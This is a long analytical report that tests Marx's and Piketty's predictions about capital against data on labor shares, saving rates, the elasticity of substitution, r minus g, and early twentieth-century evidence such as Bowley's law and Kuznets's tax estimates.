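# Falling Labor Share and Rising Wealth Concentration: A Late Test of Predictions About Capital

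## What was predicted, and the measures that test it

The capital-concentration thesis is that accumulating capital tends to raise capital's share of income, concentrate its ownership, or both. Karl Marx gave the best-known version in 1867, in the first volume of *Capital*. The French economist Thomas Piketty gave another in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (first published in French in 2013), with a different mechanism but a similar outcome. For much of the twentieth century, economists taught Marx's version as a refuted prediction, because data from the decades after the Second World War showed that labor shares were fairly steady and incomes had become more equal.

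American workers received 53.0% of the nonfarm business sector's output as compensation in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The figure is preliminary and covers only about three quarters of GDP, because the sector excludes farms, general government, nonprofit institutions and households.

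Marx predicted several things and named a particular cause for them, so one number for one country is not enough to judge whether he was right. Newer predictions of slow change are hard to test for the same reason. Gradual disempowerment, for example, is the claim that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces their participation, and some parts of that claim could come true without the others.

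### Income, wealth and their shares

Income is a flow, measured over a period, and wealth is a stock, measured at a moment. A house is wealth, and the rent it brings in over a year is income. The labor share is the part of an economy's income that people receive for work, as wages, benefits and an estimate of what the self-employed earn from their labor. The capital share is the rest: interest, dividends, rent and the profit that firms keep. This share combines the required return, which is what owners must receive before they will supply capital, with economic profit, which is what remains. Both shares can be measured gross or net, meaning before or after subtracting depreciation, the wearing-out of capital.

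A top share is the part of all income or wealth that goes to a top group, such as the richest 1%. It measures how income or wealth is divided among people, whereas the labor share depends on the kind of payment. The two measures would move together in a society where one class lived only from wages and a small class lived only from capital. English industry in the 1860s was close enough to that society for Marx to reason as if they did. But modern managers draw large salaries, and many workers now own some capital through pension funds, so the two measures need not move together today.

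In a hypothetical economy, five people have a total income of 100. One is a rich manager who also owns capital, and the other four are alike. All capital earns 5% a year, so a capital income of 20 implies wealth of 400.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager's wage | 20 | 20 | 32 |
| Manager's capital income | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Wage of each of the other four | 12 | 10 | 7 |
| Capital income of each of the other four | 3 | 5 | 5 |
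| Labor share of income | 68% | 60% | 60% |
| Manager's share of income | 40% | 40% | 52% |
| Manager's share of wealth | 62.5% | 50% | 50% |

Between the first year and the second, the labor share falls by eight points. The manager's share of income does not change, because the other four lose in wages exactly what they gain from their pension funds, and the manager's share of wealth falls. Between the second year and the third, the labor share is flat while the manager's share of income rises by twelve points, all of it from salary. The labor share and the top income share therefore show their large changes in different years. Real economies are less tidy, but the same arithmetic applies, so a falling labor share is not by itself evidence that the rich have pulled away.

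### Marx's argument, step by step

Marx's argument in *Capital Volume One* starts from competition, which imposes the laws of capitalist production on each owner as "external coercive laws". A mill owner who spends his whole profit on himself will soon face rivals who spent theirs on better machines and sell cheaper yarn. Whatever his own preferences, he has to keep enlarging his capital to preserve it, and he can enlarge it only by reinvesting.

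The effect of reinvestment on workers depends on what the owner buys. In *The General Law of Capitalist Accumulation*, chapter 25 of the volume, Marx divides capital into a constant part, which pays for machinery, buildings and materials, and a variable part, which pays wages. He grants that if the proportion between them stayed the same, growing capital would need proportionally more workers and wages would rise. But he argues that the proportion changes, because the main way to produce more cheaply is to give each worker more machinery and material. By his figures, the constant part of capital in spinning rose from one half at the start of the eighteenth century to seven eighths in his own day.

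His worked example shows the consequence. A capital of £6,000, half of it laid out in wages, employs £3,000 worth of labor. Let the capital triple to £18,000 while the part laid out in wages drops to 20%, and it employs £3,600 worth. Capital has grown by 200% and the demand for labor by 20%. (The 20% here is a fraction of the capital that owners lay out. It is a different quantity from the labor share, which is a fraction of income.)

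Machinery also displaces workers already employed. Together with people leaving the land and those in irregular work, they form what Marx calls the industrial reserve army, whose competition for jobs limits wages. His example is the English farm districts between 1849 and 1859, where the military, railways, factories and mines drew laborers away and weekly wages in Wiltshire rose from 7 to 8 shillings. The farmers brought in more machinery rather than wait for a new generation of laborers to grow up, and soon there were again more workers than jobs. Marx says repeatedly that wages can rise under this mechanism, but only within limits that keep accumulation profitable.

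The remaining steps concern the size of capitals. Concentration, in Marx's sense, is the growth of each individual capital through reinvestment. It is slow, and it is counteracted as families divide their property among heirs, new businesses split off from old ones, and the number of capitalists grows "to a greater or less extent". Centralization is the merging of capitals that already exist. Larger firms produce more cheaply and ruin smaller ones, and credit gathers scattered savings into a few hands. Centralization can happen very fast because it doesn't require total capital to grow. Marx's example is the railway, which no single fortune could have financed and which joint-stock companies built "in the twinkling of an eye". He says the process reaches its limit in a society when one capitalist or one company holds all the capital.

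The railway example also shows a gap in the argument. In a company with ten thousand small shareholders, capital is highly centralized but ownership is widely spread, so a wave of mergers need not make household wealth more unequal. In *Historical Tendency of Capitalist Accumulation*, the passage that summarizes where the process leads, Marx moves from firms to people without noting the difference. He writes that "one capitalist always kills many" and that the number of "magnates of capital" constantly diminishes. That number falls only if centralization removes owners faster than inheritance, new firms and share issues create them, and Marx doesn't estimate either rate or give a date.

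### The falling rate of profit

Friedrich Engels published the third volume of *Capital* from Marx's manuscripts in 1894, and it adds a prediction that is easy to confuse with the others. Write *c* for constant capital, *v* for wages and *s* for surplus value, which is the value that workers add beyond their wages and which covers profit, interest and rent. The rate of surplus value is *s/v*. The rate of profit measures the same surplus against the whole capital:

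rate of profit = *s* / (*c* + *v*) = (*s/v*) / (1 + *c/v*)

If *c/v* keeps rising and *s/v* stays constant, the rate of profit must fall. The chapter *The Law As Such* holds wages and surplus value at 100 each and raises constant capital from 50 to 400, which lowers the rate of profit from 66⅔% to 20%. Total profit can still grow. In another of the chapter's examples, constant capital rises from 4 million to 15 million and wages from 2 million to 3 million, so profit rises from 2 million to 3 million while the rate of profit halves from 33⅓% to 16⅔%.

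In Marx's terms, the nearest equivalent of the net capital share is *s* / (*s* + *v*), surplus value as a share of all newly added value. The match is rough because Marx measures value in labor time, while national accounts use prices. This share stays at exactly one half throughout the series in which the rate of profit falls from 66⅔% to 20%. A falling rate of profit therefore does not imply a rising capital share, and the converse does not hold either.

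For capital's share of income to rise while the rate of profit falls, the rate of surplus value (*s/v*) has to rise along with *c/v*, and Marx holds that it does. In the next chapter, *Counteracting Influences*, he ties the falling rate of profit to a rising rate of surplus value and treats both as expressions of growing productivity. Suppose that *c/v* goes from 2 to 8 while *s/v* doubles from 100% to 200%. The capital share then rises from 50% to 67%, and the rate of profit falls from 33% to 22%. Owners as a class take a larger share of income but earn less on each pound invested. This joint prediction is fairly specific, and an economy in which capital's share rose while its rate of return held steady would match only half of it.

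The rate of profit in turn affects the size of firms. According to the next chapter, *The Law of the Tendency of the Rate of Profit to Fall*, a lower rate hastens the ruin of minor capitalists, because production now requires more capital and fewer newcomers can start up. Yet the same chapter holds that capitalist production would soon collapse without counteracting tendencies that have "a continuous decentralising effect".

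Marx qualifies his predictions in this way at every stage. After stating the general law of accumulation in the first volume, he adds that it is "modified in its working by many circumstances" and leaves their analysis aside. For the rate of profit he lists six counteracting influences: more intense exploitation of workers, wages below their normal level, cheaper machinery and materials, surplus population, foreign trade, and the growth of share capital that yields a low dividend. Because of these, he writes in *Counteracting Influences*, "the law acts only as a tendency", and its effects become pronounced "only after long periods".

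These passages show that Marx did not predict a smooth progression to monopoly and misery, but they also make his predictions hard to test. He doesn't say how strong any of the six influences is, so fifty years of steady profit could mean that the law is false or that the influences were strong. Testing the outcomes separately removes part of this difficulty, because longer hours and lower wages prop up the rate of profit by raising capital's share. If those two influences kept the rate of profit from falling, the prediction about profit would fail but the prediction about shares would hold.

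### Piketty's reading, and the objections to it

Piketty compares Marx to David Ricardo, the English economist who in 1817 expected landlords to take ever more of national income as land grew scarce. He writes that both men believed a small group, landowners for Ricardo and industrial capitalists for Marx, would "inevitably claim a steadily increasing share of output and income". He calls Marx's version the "principle of infinite accumulation", in which capital accumulates in ever fewer hands and nothing inside the process stops it. Piketty argues that growth and the spread of knowledge averted this "Marxist apocalypse", and that Marx missed the possibility because his theory tacitly assumed that productivity does not grow in the long run. In Piketty's own model, wealth can grow much more unequal when the return on capital exceeds the growth rate, but this divergence does not go on forever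 and is only one of several possible futures.

Marxist critics are right to reject the charge about productivity as it is worded. Marx calls the growth of productivity the "most powerful lever of accumulation", and in his account machines could not displace workers without it. A narrower charge still holds, because Marx never works out whether steady growth in output would make the value of capital level off relative to income. He does recognize, in the third of his six influences, that cheaper machinery can keep the value of capital from growing as fast as its physical mass, but he doesn't estimate the size of this effect. If it is small, Piketty's reading fairly describes what the theory implies.

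The word "infinite" fits less well, because Marx expected accumulation to end in a political revolution rather than settle at an economic resting point. He thought a large, organized working class would take over the property of the few once the monopoly of capital had begun to hold back production. Whether that revolution was ever likely is a separate question from whether capital concentrates beforehand.

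Critics also object that Piketty counts houses and other marketable assets as capital, along with factories. For Marx, capital is a relation in which an owner of means of production hires people who have none. He writes that the tools and food stocks of Indian peasants who farmed their own land, for example, never took the form of capital. A boom in house prices therefore raises wealth as Piketty measures it, even if nothing Marx described has happened. Toscano, in *Capital (It Fails Us Now)*, the introduction to a symposium on Piketty in the journal *Historical Materialism*, finds that the book has difficulty accounting for the relations of capital, especially those with origins in colonialism and empire. *The Economics and Politics of Thomas Piketty's Theses* disputes the mechanisms by which Piketty explains the tendencies supposedly inherent in capital, as well as the sharp break he finds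 in European wealth around the First World War. Its criticisms bear more on Piketty's own theory and data than on his account of Marx.

### Seven claims

Marx's text and the common modern summaries of it together contain at least seven claims that researchers can check separately. Neither reading of Marx reduces to a single forecast that one data series could confirm.

1. Capital's share of income rises, which is the same as saying that the labor share falls.
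2. Ownership of capital concentrates among persons, so that the top shares of wealth rise.
3. Firms centralize: a few large ones account for a growing part of the assets or sales of their industries.
4. The rate of profit, meaning the income of capital divided by the value of capital, falls.
5. Accumulation itself is the cause. If the labor share fell because of a change in union law, say, the fall would be real and this claim would gain nothing from it.
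6. The tendency is general across capitalist countries. Marx presented it as a law of a mode of production, so a pattern confined to the United States would count against him.
7. The tendency shows within some stated time. Marx stated none, and anyone who tests him has to supply a period.

Many readers have also attributed to Marx a prediction that real wages would fall. That prediction failed, since workers in the industrial countries can now buy many times what their predecessors could in 1867. This report does not test it, and the argument of the first volume does not depend on it. Marx holds that the worker's lot grows worse "be his payment high or low", and he means dependence and insecurity as well as money. The labor share can also fall while pay rises. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, when the share reached its low, the Bureau of Labor Statistics recorded increases of 1.0%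 in real hourly compensation and 2.1% in output per hour.

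## Piketty's model and the dispute over substitution

Piketty's book contains two arguments that readers often confuse. The first uses what he calls the two fundamental laws of capitalism to explain how national income is divided between capital and labor. The second uses r minus g, the rate of return on capital minus the economic growth rate, to explain how wealth is divided among families. Because the two divisions can change independently, each argument needs its own test.

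### The two laws

The first law is a definition. If capital is worth β years of national income and earns a return of r a year, then

capital share = r × β

This holds in every economy at every date, so it predicts nothing until someone says how r and β behave.

The second law concerns β. Suppose that a country saves a constant fraction s of its income each year, after replacing worn-out capital, and that its income grows at the rate g. Next year's wealth is this year's wealth plus the year's saving. Dividing by next year's income gives

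β next year = (β this year + s) / (1 + g)

and β stops changing once it reaches s/g. With s = 12% and g = 2%, it settles at 6. At that level, saving 12% of income adds 2% to a stock of wealth worth 600% of income, so wealth and income grow at the same pace. If r is 5%, the capital share is 5% × 6 = 30%.

β approaches this level slowly, closing about 2% of the remaining distance each year. An economy that starts with a β of 4 therefore needs about 35 years to reach 5 and another 35 to reach 5.5. Unlike Marx's predictions, the second law implies a timescale, but it is so long that ten or twenty years of data can do little to confirm or refute the law.

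In the alarming case, growth slows to 1% while s and r stay the same, so β rises toward 12 and the capital share toward 60%. Piketty and Zucman (2015), in *Wealth and Inheritance in the Long Run*, a handbook chapter that sets out the theory behind the book, apply the formula to the whole world. Assuming growth of about 1.5% and saving of about 12%, they project that wealth will rise to between 700% and 800% of income by the end of this century, but they call these assumptions "arguably specific and uncertain". The book has a similar projection of 670% for 2100. Warshawsky rejects that projection in *Review and Critique of Piketty's Capital in the Twenty-First Century* because he finds its assumptions about saving and growth simplistic.

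The formula also leaves out changes in the price of existing assets. Crooked Timber's *It’s bargaining power all the way down* attributes almost all the historical movement in wealth relative to income to these changes. Piketty and Zucman give prices a smaller role. They find that accumulated saving explains the rise of β in the main rich countries between 1970 and 2010 relatively well, though a recovery of asset prices also contributed. In France and Germany, they attribute about a third of the fall in β between 1910 and 1950 to prices, and in Britain about half. They expect price movements to cancel out over the very long run. Even on their figures, though, the second law does not account for a large part of the change in β within any one generation.

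### The saving assumption

A more damaging objection concerns what happens to s when g falls. Krusell and Smith (2014), in *Is Piketty's "Second Law of Capitalism" Fundamental?*, start from the difference between gross and net saving. Textbook growth models usually assume that gross saving, which equals all investment, is a constant fraction of gross output. Piketty assumes that net saving, which is saving minus depreciation, is a constant fraction of net income. The two assumptions fit the same data as long as growth is steady, because every net rate corresponds to some gross rate, but they lead to different predictions when growth changes.

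The reason is that a larger capital stock needs more replacement. If a country wants to keep adding 12% of its net income to its wealth as that wealth grows relative to income, it has to save a growing share of its output. Krusell and Smith work through a case with gross saving of 26%, depreciation of 5% a year and growth that halves from 3% to 1.5%. The table gives their results for β, along with the saving rates that their formulas imply.

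| | Growth of 3% | Growth of 1.5%, gross saving rate constant | Growth of 1.5%, net saving rate constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross saving rate | 26% | 26% | 36% |
| Net saving rate | 11.6% | 7.5% | 11.6% |
| Capital as a multiple of net income (β) | 3.9 | 5.0 | 7.8 |

If the gross saving rate stays constant, β rises by less than 30% when growth slows. It doubles only if people respond by raising their gross saving from 26% of output to 36%. In the limit of zero growth, a constant gross saving rate leaves β near 7, while a constant net saving rate requires the country to invest its entire output.

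Krusell and Smith also ask what households would choose. A family with a steady wage and a steady return on its savings has no reason to keep adding to them, so it spends all its wages and interest, and its net saving is zero. American data since 1950 fit this account better than they fit a constant net saving rate. Saving was lower in decades of slower growth, and net saving was near zero in the years after the 2008 recession. The evidence is thin, with only six decadal averages for one country, and Krusell and Smith themselves call the period too short for judging the long run. They also acknowledge that Piketty and Zucman's figures for a small group of rich countries show no systematic relation between net saving and growth, which they attribute to other differences between the countries.

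The first version of their paper used a depreciation rate of 10%, which Equitable Growth's *Department of “Huh?!”–I Don’t Understand More and More of Piketty’s Critics* attacked as far too high for a whole economy. Econbrowser's *Educating Brad DeLong* (2014) replied that a constant net saving rate leads to the same absurd limit at any positive rate of depreciation. Both had a point, because the limit does not depend on the depreciation rate but the size of the effect at ordinary growth rates does. With a constant gross saving rate, halving growth from 3% to 1.5% does not come close to doubling the ratio of capital to gross output. The ratio rises by 13% if depreciation is 10%, by 23% if it is 5% and by 33% if it is 3%.

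Piketty and Zucman defend β = s/g as an accounting result that holds in the long run whatever makes people save. They accept that s may depend on g. In the standard model of a family that plans for all its descendants, s falls when growth slows, but proportionally less than growth, so β still rises, though by much less than it would if s were fixed. Their formula for that model, when the capital share is fixed at 30%, is β = 30% / (θ + γg), where θ measures the family's impatience and γ measures how strongly it prefers steady consumption. With θ at 3% and γ at 2, halving growth from 2% to 1% raises β from 4.3 to 6, an increase of 40%, compared with 100% if s were fixed.

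They also describe a model with a constant net saving rate, in which people get satisfaction from how much they add to the family fortune rather than from its total size. Some people may behave this way, but for β to double, whole countries would have to do so through a long slowdown. Jones (2014) seems right to conclude in *Pareto and Piketty* that slower growth probably raises β, but that Piketty's statement that halving growth doubles it "is not correct".

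### Why σ decides the capital share

A higher β raises capital's share only if r does not fall too far in response. As capital becomes more abundant, each additional unit adds less to output, and the elasticity of substitution σ measures how fast this happens. If σ is 1.5, a 1% fall in the cost of capital relative to wages leads firms to use 1.5% more capital per worker.

Economists often assume that σ is the same at every level of capital. Output Y then depends on capital K and labor L through the function

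Y = [aK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where a is a constant that reflects the technology. In competitive markets capital earns its marginal product, the output that one more unit of it adds. For this function the marginal product is r = aβ^(−1/σ), so a 1% rise in β lowers the return by 1/σ percent. Multiplying by β gives

capital share = r × β = aβ^((σ−1)/σ)

The exponent is positive when σ is above 1, zero when σ equals 1 and negative when σ is below 1. Suppose β is 4 and the return is 6%, so the capital share is 24%, and β then rises to 6.

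| σ | Return on capital when β = 6 | Capital share when β = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3.1% | 18.3% |
| 1 | 4.0% | 24.0% |
| 1.5 | 4.6% | 27.5% |
| Infinite | 6.0% | 36.0% |

The same accumulation raises capital's share by three and a half points or lowers it by almost six, depending on σ. The last row shows the case in which the return does not fall at all, which anyone who multiplies a larger β by an unchanged r is assuming. Piketty writes in the book that too much capital kills the return on capital, but he expects the return to fall by proportionally less than β rises. He also writes that "no self-corrective mechanism exists" to prevent β and capital's share from rising together, a passage quoted in *Piketty Digest #7* (Morton, 2014). That is true when σ is above 1, but when σ is below 1 the return falls by enough to lower capital's share as β rises.

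The row for σ = 1.5 also matches Marx's joint prediction of a higher capital share and a lower rate of profit, which he reached through a rising rate of surplus value. Piketty's model produces this result without firms having to press workers harder, because they can use extra capital without needing many more workers.

If the objection about saving is correct, these effects are smaller. With a σ of 1.5, a capital share of 24% would rise to 30% if halving growth doubled β. It would rise to only 26% with the increase in β that Krusell and Smith calculate.

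### Gross and net elasticities

Piketty measures income and returns net of depreciation, while econometricians usually estimate σ for gross output. The two elasticities differ, and the net one is always lower. When production has constant returns to scale, so that doubling both capital and labor doubles output,

σ = (F_K × F_L) / (Y × F_KL)

where F_K and F_L are the marginal products of capital and labor, and F_KL is the amount by which one more unit of capital raises the marginal product of labor. Subtracting depreciation at the rate δ changes two of the four terms. The marginal product of capital becomes F_K − δ, and output becomes Y − δK. The other two stay the same, because depreciation does not depend on the number of workers. Therefore

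net σ = gross σ × (F_K − δ)/F_K × Y/(Y − δK)

Suppose that capital is worth three years of gross output, F_K is 10% and δ is 5%. The first correction is 5/10 = 0.5. Depreciation uses up 15% of gross output, so the second correction is 1/0.85, or about 1.18. A gross σ of 1.25 is then a net σ of 1.25 × 0.5 × 1.18, or about 0.74. An estimated gross σ of 1.25 would therefore be evidence that accumulation raises capital's gross share but lowers its net share.

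The first correction matters more because depreciation subtracts a fixed amount from the return on each unit of capital. If accumulation lowers the gross return by a tenth, from 10% to 9%, the net return falls by a fifth, from 5% to 4%. The product of the two corrections is capital's net share divided by its gross share, or 17.6% over 30% in this economy. Gross σ must therefore exceed 1.7 for accumulation to raise capital's share of net income.

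### Estimates of σ

Piketty and Zucman infer σ from history. Over the long run, β and capital's share have tended to move together, and Piketty (2015), in *About Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, explains that in a model with one good and perfect competition this can happen only if σ is somewhat above 1. In the historical series that Jones reproduces for France and Britain, capital's share fell from around 40% in the mid-1800s to below 30% before the Second World War, and β fell from around 7 to around 3 with the First World War. With a fall in capital's share from 40% to 30% and a fall in β from 7 to 3, the formula gives a σ of about 1.5. This is a net elasticity, which would correspond to a gross σ of about 2.5 in the worked economy of the last section.

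The inference assumes that only the quantity of capital changed capital's share. Jones doubts the inference because Piketty's measure of capital includes land and housing. French farmland was worth almost 500% of national income in 1700 and 12% in 2010, while French housing rose from 85% of national income in 1950 to 371% in 2010, mainly because prices increased. Without land and housing, the ratio of capital to output has been fairly stable since the recovery from the Second World War. A boom in house prices can raise both β and capital's share whether or not machines easily replace workers.

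Trammell and Patel note in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that Britain and France regulated capital unusually heavily in the mid-twentieth century, which could have held down capital's income whatever the value of σ. They also cite the economist Matthew Rognlie, who finds that capital and its share of income moved in opposite directions in the two countries once he excludes housing and corrects for depreciation and relative prices.

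More direct estimates mostly put σ below 1. Robert Chirinko's 2008 survey concluded that the weight of the evidence lay between 0.4 and 0.6. Trammell and Patel cite 2021 work by Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval as an example of firm-level and industry-level estimates in which the marginal product of capital falls quickly as capital grows. They also cite a review by Michael Knoblach and colleagues of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which finds robust evidence that capital does not easily replace labor in the American economy. Among countries at the technological frontier, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares, as expected if σ is below 1. In 2014 Jones still called the literature inconclusive, because Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman had estimated a σ above 1.

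Trammell and Patel add some weaker, indirect arguments. One is that a high σ would make the rough constancy of the capital share over centuries a coincidence. But the formula gives a constant share at any σ if β is constant, so a stable share is informative only where β changed substantially, and β changed much less in the United States than in Europe. They also argue that with a high σ, capital could sustain growth almost by itself and each technical advance would permanently raise the growth rate, which has not happened. This is evidence against a σ far above 1. Krusell and Smith observe that such self-sustaining growth appears only for some parameter values, and a σ slightly above 1 need not produce it.

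Taken together, the evidence favors a gross σ below 1 in the past, and the net σ is lower again. If that is right, accumulation by itself would have reduced capital's share of income. Any rise in the share since 1980 would then need another explanation, and the claim that accumulation is the cause would fail even where the predicted outcome came true. (The estimates describe past technology, and Trammell and Patel themselves expect advanced AI to push σ above 1.)

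Piketty responded in 2015 by moving away from the argument. He wrote that a σ above 1, which one could interpret as the rise of robots, was "not my favored interpretation of the evidence", although it might matter in the future. He preferred a model with several sectors, in which real estate and energy prices vary widely and the bargaining power of owners and workers changes over time. He added that substitution between sectors can be much easier than substitution within any one sector, so low estimates of σ for single industries do not necessarily mean that it is low for the whole economy.

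This answer fits the housing data better than the one-good model does, and it changes the book's predictions. If rents and house prices rise because of planning rules and transport costs, and wages lag because workers have less bargaining power, then capital's share can rise at any σ, but s/g explains little of the rise. The rise also need not continue, since the same forces reduced capital's share earlier in the twentieth century.

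### r minus g and the top of the wealth distribution

Piketty's separate argument about who owns capital starts from how much a rich family must save for its fortune to grow as fast as the economy. If the fortune earns a return of r and the economy grows at g, the family must reinvest a fraction g/r of its capital income and can spend the rest. With r at 5%, that fraction is 20% when g is 1% and 80% when g is 4%. A larger gap between r and g therefore makes it easier for an existing fortune to keep up with the economy.

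Jones shows in a simple model how this shapes the whole distribution. Everyone starts with the same inheritance, has no labor income and spends a constant fraction of their wealth each year. Average wealth grows at g, so each person's wealth relative to the average grows at r minus g, less the spending rate and any wealth tax. People die at random. Those who live long have more years of compounding behind them, and the outcome is a Pareto distribution, in which the number of people above a threshold falls by a constant factor each time the threshold doubles. One number, η, describes how unequal it is:

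η = (r − g − wealth tax rate − spending rate) / birth rate

share of the richest 1% = 100^(η − 1)

Suppose r is 5%, spending is 1% of wealth, the wealth tax is zero and the birth rate is 4%. With growth of 2%, η is 0.5 and the richest 1% own 10% of all wealth. With growth of 1%, η is 0.75 and they own 32%. A small change in the gap between r and growth has a large effect on concentration because it compounds over a lifetime, or over several lifetimes if one reads the model as describing dynasties. Faster population growth reduces concentration because it divides inheritances among more people.

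Luck takes many forms besides a long life: some families have more children than others, some investments fail, and some heirs spend everything. In Piketty's theory, such shocks create the inequality and r minus g amplifies it. In a simulation where families differ at random in their taste for saving, raising r minus g from 2% to 3% raises the inverted Pareto coefficient from 2.28 to 3.25. (The coefficient is the average wealth of people above a high threshold divided by the threshold.) He equates this with a move from a top 1% share of 20–30%, as in Europe or the United States today, to the 50–60% of Europe before 1914. Those levels depend on how little everyone else owns. If the whole population followed the Pareto pattern, as in Jones's formula, the same two coefficients would give shares of 13% and 24%, which is also roughly a doubling.

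In his 2015 article, Piketty cautions readers against inferring too much from r > g. He writes that r > g is "certainly not a problem in itself", and that it holds in standard models where every family owns the same amount. A constant gap between r and g does not make wealth ever more unequal either, because some rich families always have bad luck and some poor ones good luck. Concentration converges to a finite level, which is higher when the gap is wider. Zucman's lecture course, *Global Inequality and Growth*, also teaches that r > g does not mean that inequality, or the capital share, will increase forever.

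The argument is weak where it assumes that slower growth widens the gap between r and g, because r may fall along with g. In the family-planning model, r equals θ + γg. With Piketty's illustrative values of 3% for θ and 2 for γ, a fall in growth from 2% to 1% lowers r from 7% to 5%, so the gap narrows from 5 points to 4. When γ equals 1, the gap does not change. In an extreme case, Jones lets the return adjust in his model and finds that wealth is perfectly equal if the population is constant, even though r is greater than g.

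Krusell and Smith tested this step in a calibrated model of the American economy in which people face unemployment and differ in patience. Reducing growth from 0.7% a quarter to zero raised the ratio of capital to income by about a third, but the gap between r and g stayed at 0.95% a quarter, and the share of the richest 1% went from 21.0% to 21.1%. The simulation assumes a γ of 1, so the gap could hardly have moved. The result is therefore evidence against predicting concentration from slow growth alone, but it doesn't show whether a gap widened by something else would concentrate wealth. Acemoglu and Robinson (2014), in *The Rise and Decline of General Laws of Capitalism*, look for the effect of r minus g in regressions across countries.

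Piketty and Zucman call the family-planning model unrealistic because it assumes that people would supply unlimited capital if the after-tax return rose slightly. Piketty attributes the largest historical changes in the gap between the return on capital and economic growth to causes outside that model. In his account, the gap was narrow in the twentieth century because of war destruction, nationalization and inflation between 1914 and 1945, followed by fast growth during reconstruction. He thinks slower population growth and competition between countries for capital might widen it again, but he calls the outcome uncertain and dependent on policy.

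Piketty also writes that he does not regard r > g as the only or even the primary tool for explaining the twentieth century or forecasting the twenty-first. He attributes most of the rise in American top income shares between 1980 and 2010 to unequal pay, including the pay of top managers, and says it has little to do with r minus g. By his own account, then, a rising top income share in the United States does not confirm his theory of wealth.

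## Stable shares and the Kuznets curve

By the 1960s, most economists had rejected the capital-concentration thesis because of two findings. Labor's share of income seemed to have stayed constant through decades of rapid capital accumulation, and the share of income going to the richest Americans had fallen by more than a third since the First World War. The constant labor share contradicts the claim that capital takes a growing part of income. The fall in top shares is less direct evidence against the claim that ownership becomes concentrated, because those shares measure income, not wealth.

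### The constant labor share

The British statistician Arthur Bowley estimated how Britain's national income was divided between 1880 and 1913 and found that the shares going to labor and property had hardly changed. Paul Samuelson later named this regularity "Bowley's law" in his textbook, according to *The alleged stability of the labour share of income in macroeconomic theories* (Krämer, 2010). But *Factor Shares in the Long Term* (Lebergott, 1964) points out that John Hicks concluded from Bowley's figures that capital's share had fallen significantly, from 34% to 31%.

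Keynes (1939) made the constancy of labor's share famous. In *Relative Movements of Real Wages and Output*, he ranked it among the best-established facts in economic statistics and admitted that it "remains a bit of a miracle". He was studying booms and slumps. If profit per unit rises with output, labor's share should fall in a boom, but he found no sign that it did. His British figures lie between 40.7% and 43.7% for various years from 1911 to 1935, and his American figures lie between 34.9% and 39.3% from 1919 to 1934.

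These figures cover only manual workers, so the pay of clerks and managers is grouped with profit. They are also less steady than Keynes's description suggests. The American share rose by 4.4 percentage points between 1919 and 1923, an eighth of its starting level. Krämer observes that economists usually called the share "relatively" stable and that there is no objective threshold for deciding whether it was.

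In 1961 the Cambridge economist Nicholas Kaldor included the constant labor share in a list of "stylized" facts, broad regularities that he thought any theory of growth should explain. The list also included a constant ratio of capital to output and a constant rate of return. Only two of these three facts are independent, because capital's share equals the rate of return multiplied by the capital-output ratio. Together they contradict both Marx's prediction of a falling rate of profit and any rise in capital's share.

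Kaldor explained the constancy by saving. In the simplest version of his theory, workers spend all their wages and only the owners of capital save. Saving must equal investment, so

profit share = investment as a share of income / fraction of profits saved

If investment is 15% of income and owners save half their profits, profits must be 30% of income. The profit share is constant as long as investment's share of income and the fraction of profits saved are constant, but Lebergott objects that Kaldor gave no sufficient reason why people's saving habits should stay the same.

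Most economists relied instead on the function that Charles Cobb and Paul Douglas had fitted to American data in 1928:

Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

Here A is the level of technology. The marginal product of capital is αY/K, so if capital earns its marginal product, its total income is αY and its share is α, however much capital the economy accumulates. This is the σ = 1 case. Cobb and Douglas estimated α at about 0.25, close to capital's actual share. Douglas wrote in 1976 that such agreement supported the competitive theory of distribution and "disproves the Marxian".

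The agreement is weaker evidence than Douglas thought. Income is by definition the sum of wages and profits. Anwar Shaikh showed in 1974 that if the two shares are constant for any reason, algebra turns this identity into an equation of the Cobb-Douglas form, with the shares as exponents. A good fit therefore confirms that shares were constant but does not show that competition or technology kept them constant. An economist who uses the function to study accumulation also assumes from the start that accumulation cannot change the shares.

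The supposed law also had political uses. Krämer notes that economists often treated it as proof that unions and political power could not change the distribution of income in the long run, which would make unions as mistaken as Marx.

### Solow's doubt

Robert Solow asked in 1958 what the labor share's stability should be compared with. An average of many industries will be steadier than any one of them because their random movements partly cancel out. In an economy of 16 equally large industries whose labor shares each vary by about 4 points, independently of one another, the national share will vary by only about 1 point (4 divided by the square root of 16). That much stability needs no special explanation. A law of constant shares would have to involve something more, such as a tendency for a fall in one industry's share to cause a rise in another's.

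Solow found that the national labor share in American data for 1929 to 1954 was no steadier than the industry shares would lead one to expect, and he suggested that Keynes's miracle "may be an optical illusion". *One of the things we know that ain't so* extends the test to 35 industries from 1958 to 1996 and reaches the same conclusion. Industry shares tended to move together, which made the national share more variable. Garrido Ruiz, in *Are Factor Shares Constant?*, finds a similar result for Spain.

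Lebergott raised a more basic objection, that estimates of American labor shares going back to 1850 or 1900 could not show whether labor's share was constant, because the statisticians had filled gaps in the records by assuming that many proportions stayed constant. He also thought it impossible to separate the labor income of farmers and shopkeepers from the return on their own capital, and the self-employed were a large part of the early workforce.

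Even an accurate series would have been a weak test of whether accumulation raises capital's share. If capital's share is 24% and the capital-income ratio rises by 10%, the formula in the previous section gives a new share of 24.8% when σ is 1.5 and 22.5% when σ is 0.6. Errors in the early data could easily hide a change of either size. Kaldor's fact was evidence against predictions of a large and steady rise in capital's share, but it could not show how a much larger accumulation of capital would affect that share.

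### Kuznets's tax data

The evidence on top incomes was better. The American economist Simon Kuznets used returns from the federal income tax, which began in 1913, to estimate the share of income the richest groups received. Few Americans filed returns in the early years, so the returns alone could not show the distribution of income across the whole population. Kuznets therefore divided the income that the top groups reported by separate estimates of the country's total income. The table gives averages, before tax and excluding capital gains, from Kuznets and Jenks (1953), in *Changes in Income Shares over Time, Several Variants, 1913-1948*.

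| Period | Share of the top 1% | Share of the top 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1913–1918 | 14.0% | no estimate |
| 1919–1928 | 13.4% | 24.6% |
| 1929–1938 | 12.9% | 24.8% |
| 1939–1948 | 9.9% | 19.4% |

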